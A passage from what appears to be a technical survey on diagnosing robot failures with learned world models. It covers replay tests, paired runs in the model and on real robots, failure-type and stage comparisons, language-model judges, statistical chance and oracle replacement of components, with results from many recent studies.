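A wrong final image doesn't show where the prediction went wrong. The world model may have drawn the arm in the wrong place, or it may have drawn the arm correctly and moved the mug without a touch. Co, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSimProbe*, separate the two with what they call the Observable Simulator Contract, a minimum that any simulator of a robot should meet:

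$$\hat r \approx \Phi_R(r_0, e_0, a), \qquad \hat e \approx \Phi_E(e_0, \hat r).$$

Here $r_0$ and $e_0$ are the starting states of the robot and its surroundings, $a$ is the list of actions, and $\hat r$ and $\hat e$ are the predicted motion of the robot and the predicted response of everything else. $\Phi_R$ and $\Phi_E$ are the correct physics. The first condition requires the robot to move as the actions imply. The second requires the surroundings to respond correctly to the robot's predicted motion, even if that motion is wrong. If the model places the gripper two centimetres too far left, where it would not knock over the mug, and predicts that the mug stays standing, the prediction violates only the first condition.

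Co and colleagues tested six world models on more than 18,000 cases. They used three hand-built simulators as reference environments, so they could run any action and see the correct result, though "correct" here means agreement with the simulator.

One test nudges a single command slightly, then by more, and checks whether the predicted video changes in the right proportion. The models generally responded too weakly. In a case study of stacking cubes, a nudge of 0.05 was enough to make the stack fail in the simulator. LingBot-VA kept predicting success until the nudge reached 0.374, and Cosmos-3-Nano until it reached 1.78, about 36 times the simulator's limit. A policy with errors between the simulator's limit and the world model's would appear to succeed in the world model but fail in the simulator.

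Other tests changed the source of the actions. When the researchers took actions recorded for one task and ran them in the scene of another, predictions of the arm's motion got worse as the motion became less typical of the scene. All six models were also 11 to 16 points better on actions from a policy late in its training than on actions from an early version. This makes diagnosis harder, because a team investigates a policy when it performs badly, which is when the world model's predictions are least reliable.

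For the second condition, the researchers built cases in which the arm touches nothing and every object should stay where it is. A model failed a case if it moved an object or didn't move the arm. The models passed 75% of the cases with an extra object in the scene, 55% of those with an object close to the arm's path, and only 39% of those where the scene looked like a grasp but the commands didn't produce one. The researchers had looked for the opposite mistake, in which an object stays still when the arm pushes it, and found it rare.

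When contact did occur, the models rarely produced the right kind of motion. The researchers used a vision-language model to classify each video as one of eight interactions, such as a push, a tap or a knock. Its labels matched the simulator in 18% to 22% of cases, depending on which model generated the video. Random guessing would match in 12.5%.

*WorldSimProbe* also shows that measuring tools can give wrong results. A vision-language model judged that the arm had followed its commands in 92% of the runs with unfamiliar actions, while people put the figure at 42%. Another common method uses a second network to infer the actions from the generated video, then compares the inferred actions with those supplied. On correct videos from the hand-built simulator, that network's errors were three to six times as large for unfamiliar actions as for expert ones, so its errors would have been attributed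 to the world model even if the world model were perfect. *WorldSimProbe* instead compares the direction and speed of the arm's movement in the generated video, pixel by pixel, with those in the simulator's video. On the same unfamiliar actions, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.75 with human ratings.

Some evidence suggests that the scores matter in practice. On one task, the researchers trained policies on videos generated by three of the world models. The policies all succeeded 78% to 86% of the time on ordinary trajectories. On unusual ones they succeeded 53%, 34% and 21% of the time, which matched the order of the world models' accuracy on unusual actions. Results from three models on one task are weak evidence for a general rule. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports a score of 85.7 for a newer model on the no-contact test in one simulator, compared with 77.5 for the best model in the original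 study. It cautions that high scores indicate fidelity as a simulator, not usefulness in later tasks.

### Judging a prediction from the inside

Sometimes a team has no recording for the actions it wants to test, and can only ask whether the imagined run makes sense. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, suspected that world models continue motions smoothly without representing the forces behind them. Their measure, the imagined kinematic-consistency error, is

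$$\text{iKCE} = \frac1T \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big\lVert \hat x_{t+1} - \text{kin}(\hat x_t) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat x_t$ is the imagined position and velocity at step $t$, and $\text{kin}(\hat x_t)$ is where the object would be one step later if it simply kept its velocity. A low value isn't a good mark. A model that slid every object along at constant speed for ever would score zero. What counts is whether the value changes when the physics does, since feet that slip or strike the ground interrupt a steady motion.

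The researchers trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated two-legged figure walk, then varied the ground friction across 13 settings. On slippery ground, the policy's reward fell from about 650 to about 200. The measure rose in the hand-built physics engine but stayed flat in the imagined runs, so the world model had missed a change in the physics that the measure could detect. The model did respond when the researchers added noise to the joint positions.

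The model had trained at only one level of friction, which might explain why it didn't predict slipping, so the researchers trained another on the full range. Its imagined runs were just as flat. But each imagined run began from only five real observations, covering an eighth of a second, which is less than one stride. Even a perfect world model might not have been able to tell from them how slippery the ground was. The runs may therefore be flat partly because the observations contained too little information, as well as because the model hadn't learned the physics. A test with longer openings would help to separate these explanations. The measure also needs long runs, because up to 32 steps it showed no clear effect of friction even in the physics engine. The evidence comes from one family of models and one task.

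Checking whether a model's predictions are consistent with each other has a similar weakness. *IMPLY* (2026) uses a world model to simulate pushing the same object at several speeds, then works out the mass and friction implied by each simulated push. If the estimates differ, the model hasn't kept the object's properties constant. But a model that ignores the object altogether, and predicts the same motion for a full mug and an empty one, will be perfectly consistent. Self-consistency picked the better evidence for 52% of objects, close to chance. Adding real observations to the comparison raised this to 73%, and two observed pushes were enough to detect a model that ignored the object.

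### Strange policies in a familiar model

Testing with fixed actions leaves out the feedback between the policy and the world model. A team can restore some of that feedback by running an unrelated policy inside the world model, which avoids relying on the policy trained alongside it.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested the world models of five systems without their original policies. Each system learns to play Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, partly inside its own world model. The researchers froze each world model after training, let a policy that had learned in the real game play inside it, and judged the results by eye. In one model the ball vanished, in another the paddle did, and in a third the ball reversed direction for no reason. The same models had produced games that looked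 right with their original policies, so a tester who used only those policies could have passed all five.

They also trained new policies from scratch inside each frozen model and then tested them in the real game:

| System | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
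| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The original policies trained while their world models kept learning from new games. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a model may only need to be accurate about situations close to what the policy currently does, because new data corrects it as the policy changes. To test this, they froze the models partway through and kept training the policies. Two of the five systems got worse, one was slightly affected, one was unaffected and one showed no consistent pattern, so this explains at most part of the gap. Each system had only one training run, though four of them showed a similar gap in most of 26 Atari games.

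Four of these world models supported strong play but failed when used to train someone else's policy. Whether a world model is good enough therefore depends on the policy, and a team that reuses a model with a new policy has to test it again.

The researchers also tried to repair the models by giving the ball's pixels extra weight during training. The ball covers few pixels, so errors in it normally add little to a model's training loss. With the extra weight, policies trained inside four of the five models gained between 6 and 12 points on average, although all remained far from a perfect score. The researchers chose the weight using the same test, so the gain is somewhat overstated. A sharper ball did not help STORM, whose main fault was a poor response to actions.

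In driving, a recorded log can serve as the unrelated policy. A world model of traffic usually predicts every vehicle, including the one under test, so if the traffic looks unrealistic, nobody can tell whether the fault lies in the test vehicle's driving or in the model of the other vehicles. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) ran each scene twice, once with the model controlling every vehicle and once with the test vehicle replaying its recorded path while the model controlled the rest.

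They compared a realism score for the two runs. If the surrounding traffic became less realistic when the test vehicle followed its real path, they counted a "simulation confusion". If it became more realistic, they counted a "policy confusion", because the model's driving of the test vehicle had apparently disrupted the traffic. They tested the TrafficBots V1.5 model in 4,393 scenes. Counting only score changes of more than 0.05, the rates were 25% for simulation confusion and 11% for policy confusion. With a threshold of 0.035, they were 30% and 13%.

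In one scene, the recorded vehicle stopped for a yellow light and the simulated vehicle behind drove into it. When the model controlled both vehicles, neither stopped, and there was no collision. A driving policy trained in this model could learn that stopping at lights is dangerous.

However, the rates don't measure how much each component is to blame, because a vehicle that replays its log can't react. If the simulated car in front brakes a second earlier than the real one did, which may be realistic, the replayed vehicle will hit it, and the method will attribute the collision to the traffic model. The method is better at finding scenes that need a closer look than at determining what caused each collision.

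### Does a good score clear the model?

Engineers train a world model to make the recorded next states as likely as possible, then use it to earn reward, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good control. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running animal, and compared each model's likelihood score with the reward a planner earned using it. On data from expert runs, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. On data that covered the whole range of possible states, they found no clear trend.

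The researchers then used a search procedure to alter one model of the cart. It changed only the last layer, about 1% of the network's parameters, to make the planner do as badly as possible while keeping the likelihood high. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. The altered model produced nearly the same plans as before except around one moment, but that difference was enough to lower the reward. The experiment shows that a good likelihood score can't rule out a bad model. It doesn't show how often the two occur together, because such a model is unlikely to arise by accident.

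One response is to give more weight to the errors that matter. Lambert and colleagues did this for states near the best known trajectory, and the planner learned from less data. But they needed to know that trajectory before they could weight the errors.

Another is to score the decision instead of the prediction. The AI company Reka describes a test in which a world model predicts the total reward of every action sequence on a fixed menu, and a simple rule picks the one with the highest prediction. The score is the normalised regret,

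$$\frac{\text{best return} - \text{true return of the chosen sequence}}{\text{best return} - \text{worst return}}.$$

Suppose three reaches for the mug really succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. A model that predicts 40%, 70% and 100% is wrong by 20 points every time, but the best reach still has the highest prediction and is chosen, so the model's regret is 0. A model that predicts 20%, 68% and 66% is wrong by only about 11 points on average, but the second reach is chosen, so its regret is 0.5. The second model is worse for choosing among these reaches even though its prediction error is lower.

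The regret still depends on the set of candidate actions and the rule for choosing among them. A model with zero regret on three candidate reaches may still be open to model exploitation by a planner that searches thousands. Scoring decisions brings a small, fixed policy back into the test, and the result holds for that policy. *GigaWorld-1* similarly argues that accurate replay is not enough to show that a model can evaluate policies, and that a team has to run the same policies in the model and on the robot to show this.

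For the missed mug, the strongest result the team can get from replay is a clear mismatch on the failed run itself, repeated often enough to rule out chance. Because replay doesn't involve the policy, this would show that the world model made an error, but not that the error caused the miss.

A match between the world model's prediction and the recording is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the team can replay only the actions the robot took. If the world model wrongly predicted that a reach from the right would fail, and the robot therefore never tried it, the team has no recording to check that prediction against.

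## Running one policy in the world model and in reality

Unlike open-loop replay, a paired run includes the policy in the test. The team runs the same policy on the same task from the same starting state, once in the world model and once in the reference environment, and compares the results. Both runs are closed loop, so the policy reacts to generated images in the first and real images in the second.

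For the kitchen arm, the team saves the first camera image, the joint positions and the instruction from a real reach, then starts the world model from them and lets the policy choose the actions. The two runs can diverge after the first step, so a paired run can reveal failures that arise from the loop between the policy and the world model. A paired run is also harder to interpret than a replay, because by step 12 both the images and the actions may differ.

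### Four outcomes

| In the world model | On the robot | What the pair suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | There is no failure to trace from this starting state | The world model may show success whatever the policy does |
| Fails | Fails | The policy has a weakness that appears in both settings | The two failures may have different causes |
| Succeeds | Fails | The world model leaves out something that defeats the policy | Chance, a judge that passed a bad video, or a hardware fault |
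| Fails | Succeeds | The world model adds a difficulty that the robot doesn't face | Chance, or a judge that rejected a good video |

The third row means different things depending on how the team uses the world model. A model used only to evaluate policies can't have caused the real robot's miss, but a policy trained inside the model may have learned a grasp that works only there.

The transfer gap depends only on the last two rows. It equals the share of pairs that succeed only in the model minus the share that succeed only on the robot. If each share is 30%, the gap is zero, even though the model gave the wrong result for 60% of the starting states.

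### Failing in both doesn't prove a policy fault

Suppose that on the real counter, the gripper closes two centimetres left of the mug's handle. In the generated run, it reaches the handle, but the mug melts when the fingers touch it. Both runs fail, but only the real one contains a mistake by the policy. Correcting the policy's aim would fix the real failure but not the generated one.

When failures are common, a policy will often fail in both the world model and reality by coincidence. If it fails in half of its real runs, and errors in the world model cause unrelated failures in 60% of the generated runs, 30% of the pairs will fail in both.

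*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to put a cloth in a basket. In the reference run, the robot tries to grasp the cloth but drops it. In the generated run, the same policy tries to grasp the basket. An engineer who saw only the generated run would conclude that the policy chooses the wrong targets, and might spend weeks improving how it understands instructions when the problem is its grip. The policy may have responded sensibly to a bad image, for instance if the cloth had faded from view, but the labels on the two runs can't show whether this happened.

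### Comparing how policies fail

Zhang and colleagues tested whether seven world models reproduce the way policies fail. They used two hand-built simulators and one real robot as reference environments:

| Reference environment | Tasks | Policies per task | Reference runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, a simulated single arm | 10 | 3 | 1,500 |
| RoboTwin, a simulated pair of arms | 20 | 5 | 5,000 |
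| G1, a real humanoid robot | 2 | 4 | 400 |

Each policy made 50 reference runs per task and also ran in seven world models from the same starting points, except that one world model, BWM, was used only on RoboTwin. Two human experts labelled every failure, and a third settled their disagreements.

The researchers also ran the policies a second time in the two simulators. The difference between the first and second sets of runs shows how much disagreement chance would produce even with a perfect world model.

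Much as REFLECT does, they sorted failures into planning failures (a wrong target, subgoal or order) and execution failures. For each policy and task, they then calculated

$$\text{type error} = \tfrac12\Big(\big|f_{\text{plan}} - \hat f_{\text{plan}}\big| + \big|f_{\text{exec}} - \hat f_{\text{exec}}\big|\Big),$$

where $f$ is the share of all reference runs, including successes, that end in that type of failure, and $\hat f$ is the same share in the world model. Suppose a policy fails half the time in both settings. In the reference environment, 10% of its runs end in planning failures and 40% in execution failures, while in the model these figures are reversed. The success rates match exactly, but the type error is 30 percentage points.

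On RoboTwin, the average type error ranged from 15.9 points for the best world model to 33.5 for the worst. The repeated reference runs differed by 6.1 points, so chance explains only a small part of these errors. On LIBERO, the models' errors ranged from 27.1 to 38.1 points, compared with 4.5 for the repeated runs.

Type error can also be high when the model shows the right kind of failure at the wrong rate. If a policy fails in 20% of reference runs and 80% of generated ones, and all these are execution failures, the type error is again 30 points. Something similar happened in a LIBERO task of putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket. In the simulator, the most common failure was at the first grasp, where 18% to 36% of runs failed, depending on the policy. In the world model DreamDojo, the most common failure was at the same stage, but it occurred in 98% to 100% of runs.

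### When and where the policy fails

The researchers also divided each task into stages, such as reaching, grasping, moving and placing, and recorded the first stage where something decisive went wrong. The results below are percentages of all runs for a policy called FastWAM, which had to arrange three blocks by size.

| Stage of the failure | RoboTwin simulator | A2World | DreamDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
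| Reaching for a block | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| Grasping the small block | 66% | 20% | 6% |
| Moving a block to the right | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Placing a block | 16% | 44% | 46% |
| Later grasps and moves | 4% | 4% | 12% |
| All of these stages | 88% | 90% | 76% |

The total for the world model A2World is within two points of the simulator's. But the policy's main problem in the simulator is grasping the small block, while in A2World it is placing blocks, so a team that relied on A2World would train the policy on the wrong skill.

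Failure in both A2World and the simulator can be weak evidence that the two failures are related. Given these figures, if the results in A2World were unrelated to those in the simulator, 79% of pairs would still fail in both, but only 21% would fail at the same stage. Zhang and colleagues report frequencies, not results for each pair, so their figures don't show how often the two failures matched.

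The stage error is the sum of the differences over all stages, so it ranges from 0 to 2. On RoboTwin, it averaged between 0.63 and 0.82 for the seven models and 0.09 for the repeated reference runs.

A world model might get the frequencies wrong and still show which of two policies fails more often at a given stage. To test this, the researchers calculated correlations across the five RoboTwin policies, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relationship. The best model for success rates, DW05, had a correlation of 0.597 with the simulator. For failures at particular stages, its correlation was 0.052, and no model exceeded 0.095. The repeated runs had correlations of 0.942 for success rates and 0.903 for stages, so the simulator contained consistent differences between policies that the models could have reproduced.

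In a third test, the researchers looked for small changes to a scene that make a policy fail. They moved, turned or resized one object in steps, ran the policy ten times in each condition, and selected pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They settled on 60 such pairs in each simulator, measured the success rates again with new runs, and ran the policy ten times per condition in each world model.

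Turning a bottle from −60° to −80° lowered one policy's success rate in RoboTwin from 100% to 0%. Of seven world models, four predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. A team that relied on any of them would greatly overestimate the policy's robustness.

Across all 60 RoboTwin pairs and seven models, 95.2% of the predictions understated the change. Part of this is unavoidable, since no model can overstate a fall from 100% to 0%. But the models also often got the direction wrong. Even the best model for each kind of change identified the worse condition in only 69% of cases for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size.

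On LIBERO, the models identified the worse condition in at most 17.5% of cases. This rate can fall below chance because the scoring counts a prediction of no change as wrong. Turning a book from 40° to 50°, for example, lowered success in the simulator from 100% to 70%. Three models predicted 0% success at both angles, so they couldn't show that the turn made the policy fail more often.

On the real G1 robot, type errors ranged from 9.2 to 23.6 points and stage errors from 0.34 to 0.83. The lowest of these are below the lowest errors in the simulator, but they come from only two tasks. Without a second set of real runs, it is also unknown how much chance affected them. A2World had the lowest errors for sweeping rubbish, and GE-Sim 2.0 had the lowest for collecting clothes.

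### World models as judges of which policy is better

Other studies ask only whether a world model puts policies in the right order, and their results are much more favourable.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested eight versions of a Google DeepMind policy for a two-armed robot. They adapted Veo, the company's video generator, to respond to robot movements, and compared eight-second generated runs with real ones on five tasks. Over 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the generated runs ranked the policies accurately. Predicted success rates were lower than real ones but rose almost linearly with them.

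They then added soft toys to the scenes, changed the background or asked for an unfamiliar object. For their best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86. To measure ranking errors, they took each kind of change and found the largest real difference in success between it and any other that the model had ranked on the wrong side of it. These differences averaged 0.06, so the model mostly misranked changes that had similar effects.

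The strongest correlation comes from Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*. They ran eight policies from the starting images of RoboArena, a programme that tests policies on real robots in many places. The policies' scores over 4,186 generated runs had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. The comparison took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor, without a robot.

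In an earlier study, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) reported success rates in both a world model and the LIBERO simulator. They tested the OpenVLA policy, whose runs had supplied some of the world model's training data, and then added random noise to OpenVLA's actions to create unfamiliar policies.

| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
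|---|---|---|
| Original, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| Original, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| Original, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| Original, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| Low noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| Medium noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| High noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues point out that the world model keeps the order of the original policy's four groups of tasks and of the three noisy policies. The order changes when the two sets of results are combined. Averaged over the four groups, the original policy succeeds 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the world model. The low-noise policy succeeds 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in the world model, so the model ranks it above the original. The 50% estimate has a standard error of 15 points, so the reversal could be chance, but the world model still fails to reproduce the 58-point gap between the two policies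 in LIBERO.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on the policy, so a team can't correct it by adding a fixed amount to every prediction. The world model's rankings are most reliable for policies that resemble each other and the training data. *WorldGym*, a later version of the study, reports that success rates in the model correlate highly with those on real robots for several policies.

Several differences may explain why *RoboWorld* reports 0.989 and the best model in *WorldFailBench* reaches only 0.597. Jeon and colleagues averaged about 520 generated runs per policy over many tasks, whereas Zhang and colleagues calculated a correlation for each task from 50 runs per policy and then averaged the correlations. Three of the five RoboTwin policies were also versions of the same policy trained on different amounts of data, and these versions may be harder to tell apart. The world models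 and scoring methods also differed.

### How the ranking can be right and the diagnosis wrong

A world model can rank policies correctly even if most of the failures it shows come from its own errors, because ranking only requires better policies to score higher.

Suppose a world model draws contact so badly that it ruins 40% of the runs that would have succeeded on the robot, whichever policy is running. Suppose also that every real failure appears as a failure in the model. Three policies might then score as follows:

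| Policy | Success on the robot | Success in the model | Failures in the model | Share of those failures caused by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 54% | 46% | 78% |
| B | 60% | 36% | 64% | 38% |
| C | 30% | 18% | 82% | 15% |

The correlation between the two success rates is exactly 1, but an engineer who studies policy A's failures in the world model will mostly see the world model's mistakes. This share grows as the policy improves, because the policy itself fails less often while the world model still turns the same share of its successes into failures. Generated videos are therefore least reliable when a team uses them to improve its best policy.

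Generated videos sometimes show the same failure that occurs in reality. When Choromanski and colleagues told their policy to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, the videos showed it heading for a banana instead. Many of the generated failures with new objects followed this pattern. The researchers also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated video, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors on the keyboard. The policy did the same when they recreated both scenes with real props. Jeon and colleagues similarly show a policy choosing the wrong object both in their model and on the robot.

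In most of these examples, the mistake is visible before the robot has to grip anything. A world model that renders the arm well but contact badly, as many do in replay tests, may therefore still be useful for finding such mistakes. But these examples are selected cases, and the broader evidence is mixed. In *WorldFailBench*, only four of the seven models tracked differences in planning failures better than those in execution failures.

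### Errors by the judge

To judge the generated videos, Choromanski and colleagues used people, while Jeon and colleagues used GPT-4o, which scored each run from 0 to 5:

| Score | What the judge should see |
|---|---|
| 5 | The robot completes the task |
| 4 | The robot handles the right object but doesn't finish, or the world model breaks down while it does so |
| 3 | The world model breaks down at the moment of contact |
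| 2 | The robot gets near the right object |
| 1 | The world model breaks down during the approach |
| 0 | Anything else |

This scale is meant to separate the policy's failures from the model's. If the mug melts when the gripper touches it, the policy gets 3 points for getting that far. These scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard, compared with 0.901 for a plain success rate. But the partial credit doesn't show what would have happened next, so a policy that was about to drop the mug gets the same 3 points as one that would have lifted it.

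The judge, GPT-4o, also scored runs too high, averaging about one point above human scores in about 100 runs that people checked. It rated some videos as successes or near successes even though the scene hardly changed. This inflation does little harm to a ranking if it affects every policy equally. With a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was still 0.944.

The same error matters more when sorting pairs into the four outcomes. Suppose 100 pairs fail in both settings, but the judge passes 20% of the failed generated videos. Twenty pairs then appear to succeed only in the world model, and the team mistakes the judge's error for an overly optimistic world model.

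Quevedo and colleagues checked GPT-4o on real and simulated recordings with known results. On real robot recordings, it passed 3% of failures and rejected 19% of successes. If the true success rate is $s$, such a judge will report

$$0.81\,s + 0.03\,(1 - s),$$

so a policy that succeeds half the time will appear to succeed 42% of the time. Here the judge was too strict, whereas in *RoboWorld* the same language model was too generous. The instructions and scoring differed, but so did the videos, because the first check used genuine recordings and the second used generated ones. A team therefore has to check its judge on generated videos as well as real ones.

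Zhang and colleagues reduced such errors by using two language models to judge each outcome. Their verdicts matched on 90.1% of videos, and an expert decided the rest. In an audit of the videos with matching verdicts, the shared verdict agreed with human judgement 97% of the time.

Time limits can also turn slow successes into failures. To check this on RoboTwin, the researchers extended 3,500 generated runs that had failed by reaching the limit. Only 17 then succeeded, so the limit had little effect.

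### Chance

As with replay, even a perfect world model won't always match the robot. If the arm succeeds half the time from a given starting state, and chance acts independently in the two runs, each of the four combinations of success and failure will occur in a quarter of the pairs. A single success in the model paired with a failure on the robot is therefore weak evidence of an error in the world model.

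Ten pairs may not be enough either. For the arm that succeeds in nine out of ten simulated reaches and five out of ten real ones, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 55% to nearly 100% in simulation and 19% to 81% in reality. These intervals overlap widely.

Because the runs are paired, the team can use a more sensitive test that considers only the pairs with different results. In the clearest case, four pairs succeed only in the model and none only on the robot. If both kinds of disagreement were equally likely, all four would go the same way with probability $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 12.5\%$. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so even a 40-point gap in 10 pairs could be chance. With the same proportions in 50 pairs, 20 would succeed only in the model and none only on the robot, and the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is about two in a million.

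Correlations between policies are uncertain for the same reason. If eight policies are treated as a random sample, a correlation of 0.901 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.54 to 0.98. Running each policy more times makes its success rate more precise, but checking whether the ranking holds beyond the original eight requires testing more policies.

The team can measure the effect of chance by running the robot twice from each starting state, as Zhang and colleagues did with their simulators. Suppose 30 out of 100 starting states lead to failure in the first set of real runs, and only 20 of those lead to failure again in the second. Even a perfect world model should reproduce only about 20 of the 30 failures. If the team's world model reproduces 12, the team has to explain a shortfall of about 8 failures rather than 18.

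## Replacing one component and holding the rest fixed

An oracle replacement changes the robot and keeps the world the same, whereas a paired run tests one robot in two worlds. The team swaps one learned component for a perfect or near-perfect one, leaves everything else alone, and measures how much the success rate changes. For the kitchen arm, the effect of the world model, $W$, is the change in success rate when the true dynamics replace the learned model.

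### Planners with a perfect model

Replacing the learned model is easiest when the whole task runs in a hand-built simulator, because the planner can use a copy of that simulator as its model. Published code for one standard planner has a setting that replaces the learned dynamics with the true ones.

By 2019, researchers who trained agents with learned models were calling a common performance plateau the dynamics bottleneck. *Planning with Exploration* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that keeps collecting data while its performance stays stuck at a local optimum. A planner that uses the true dynamics has no model to learn, so comparing its score with the agent's shows how much a better model could help. Wang and colleagues attributed the plateau to errors in the predicted reward of whole trajectories, and they addressed it by making the agent explore more. If they are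 right, replacing the learned model with the true dynamics would locate the fault in the model, but a team would fix it by changing how the policy collects data.

Differences in training data can confound a comparison between models. Lutter et al. (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, compared learned models with the true simulator on five simulated control tasks. They first collected a dataset from the training of a model-free agent. With a dataset like this, every model can learn from the same examples, and a planner that explores well doesn't improve its own model by collecting better data.

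The benefit a perfect model can bring also depends on when the system plans. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) studied MuZero, a system that learns a model and searches ahead in it. The search helped most during training, by giving the policy better targets to learn from and producing more informative data. At test time, searching improved results in unfamiliar situations only slightly, and only with a highly accurate model. Shallow searches often did as well as deep ones.

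For a system like this, the team may have to use the true dynamics in training as well as at test time. The same work suggests that many popular test environments don't require sophisticated planning, and a perfect model helps little in those environments.

If the robot still fails with the true dynamics, poor search is only one possible cause. *Agentic World Modeling* lists exploration, reward specification and safety as further requirements for good closed-loop performance.

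### What has to stay the same

An oracle model can give an agent extra information as well as accurate predictions. In a toy experiment in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent that sees only part of the environment's state has to move right, which carries a penalty, to reach a prize. An agent that planned with a perfect model learned much better than one that didn't plan. But the perfect model also gave the planning agent access to the full state, which allowed it to make fewer penalized moves.

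The kitchen arm's team would face the same problem if it replaced the learned model, which receives a camera image, with a physics engine that receives the mug's exact position. To isolate the effect of prediction, the team would have to give both planners the exact position, or give the engine a position estimated from the camera image.

The search budget also affects success. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested many world models with one planning procedure. A proposal policy suggests several plans, the world model generates images of where each would lead, and a revision policy picks the best plan. The robot carries it out and the cycle repeats. In one task, the robot moves through a simulated building to identify an object that is partly hidden or hard to recognise from where it stands. With a world model called SVD, increasing the average number of futures generated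 per episode from 3 to 11 raised success from 53% to 61%. This 8-point gain is almost as large as the 10-point gap between the worst and best world models tested with the same proposal policy, which scored 55% and 65%.

A team that wants to measure prediction quality should therefore fix the number of imagined futures. Fixing the computing time instead may be the right choice for a robot that has to act quickly, but a slow, accurate model will then produce fewer futures, and $W$ will include the effect of its speed.

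Using the same random seeds and starting positions in both sets of runs makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the arm succeeds in 40 out of 100 runs with the learned model and 70 out of 100 with the true dynamics. If the two sets of runs are independent, the 30-point difference has a standard error of 6.7 points. If they share starting positions, and every start that succeeds with the learned model also succeeds with the true dynamics, the standard error falls to 4.6 points.

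### One planning procedure, many world models

Besides recognising objects, Zhang and colleagues' simulated robots had to reach the place shown in a photograph, answer questions about a building after exploring it, and move objects with an arm. For three of the four tasks, the researchers tried the same world models with two proposal policies. The stronger policy was a vision-language model. The weaker one was a simple rule for recognition and navigation and a small learned policy for manipulation. These are the results with SVD, after further training:

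| Task | Weaker policy alone | Weaker policy with SVD | Stronger policy alone | Stronger policy with SVD | Interaction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 39.0% | 60.6% | 50.3% | 61.0% | −11 |
| Navigation | 2.1% | 20.8% | 35.4% | 43.1% | −11 |
| Manipulation | 24.0% | 44.7% | 44.5% | 46.5% | −19 |

The comparison is between having a world model and having none, rather than between a learned model and a perfect one, but it shows why a team needs to replace the components in both orders. In manipulation, the world model adds 21 points to the weaker policy and only 2 to the stronger one, and the 2-point gain could be chance in 200 runs. A team that tested only the stronger policy would conclude that the world model hardly matters.

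The negative interactions make sense if the world model mainly helps to reject bad plans, since a better policy proposes fewer of them. But adding the world model also adds the revision policy, which chooses among several plans, so some of the gain may come from choosing rather than from the predictions. Giving the revision policy the same plans without any images would help separate the two effects.

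Zhang and colleagues rated image quality with two networks that predict human preferences, and found that some highly rated world models helped the robot little. Success rose more consistently with controllability, which they measured as the similarity between the predicted image and what the simulator showed after the same action. Hou and colleagues ran a wider set of tests and similarly concluded that reliable decisions are a better sign of a useful model than pixel-level accuracy.

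Zhang and colleagues then trained several of the video generators further on images paired with actions. Recognition with Wan2.1 rose from 58.3% to 62.6%, and navigation from 38.2% to 45.1%. When the training set grew from 400 examples to 80,000, recognition rose from 60.3% to 63.3% with Wan2.1 and from 56.8% to 61.0% with SVD. Wan2.2, a newer generator pretrained on many more web videos, did about as well as Wan2.1 after 40,000 examples. The researchers concluded that collecting action data is more effective than upgrading the generator.

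However, the further training changed the models' inputs as well as the data. The original versions of Wan2.1 and SVD had a normal front view and took text or an image as input, while the retrained models received panoramic images and took actions. Another test with the front view helps to separate the effects of these changes. SVD scored 57.7% on recognition before training, 57.9% after training with the front view, and 61.0% after training with the panorama, so its gain seems to depend on the wider view. Wan2.1 rose from 58.3% to 62.3% with the front view, and the panorama added only 0.4 points. Each of these figures has a standard error of about 2 points, so even the larger differences are uncertain.

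The main comparisons rank the learned world models, but none of them tests the planner with a perfect world model. They therefore don't show how much lower the success rate is with the best learned model than with a perfect one.

### Replacing the predicted future

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, came closer to an oracle replacement. They studied cascaded systems, which use an action decoder to turn a generated video into motor commands. They trained a decoder called AoE on 9,637 hours of recordings, froze it, and changed only the source of the images. These are the results on simulated LIBERO tasks that neither the decoder nor the video generator had trained on:

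| Source of the actions | Success |
|---|---|
| Recorded actions, replayed directly | 72.3% |
| AoE, from recorded images | 57.0% |
| AoE, from images generated by Wan2.2 | 0.3% |
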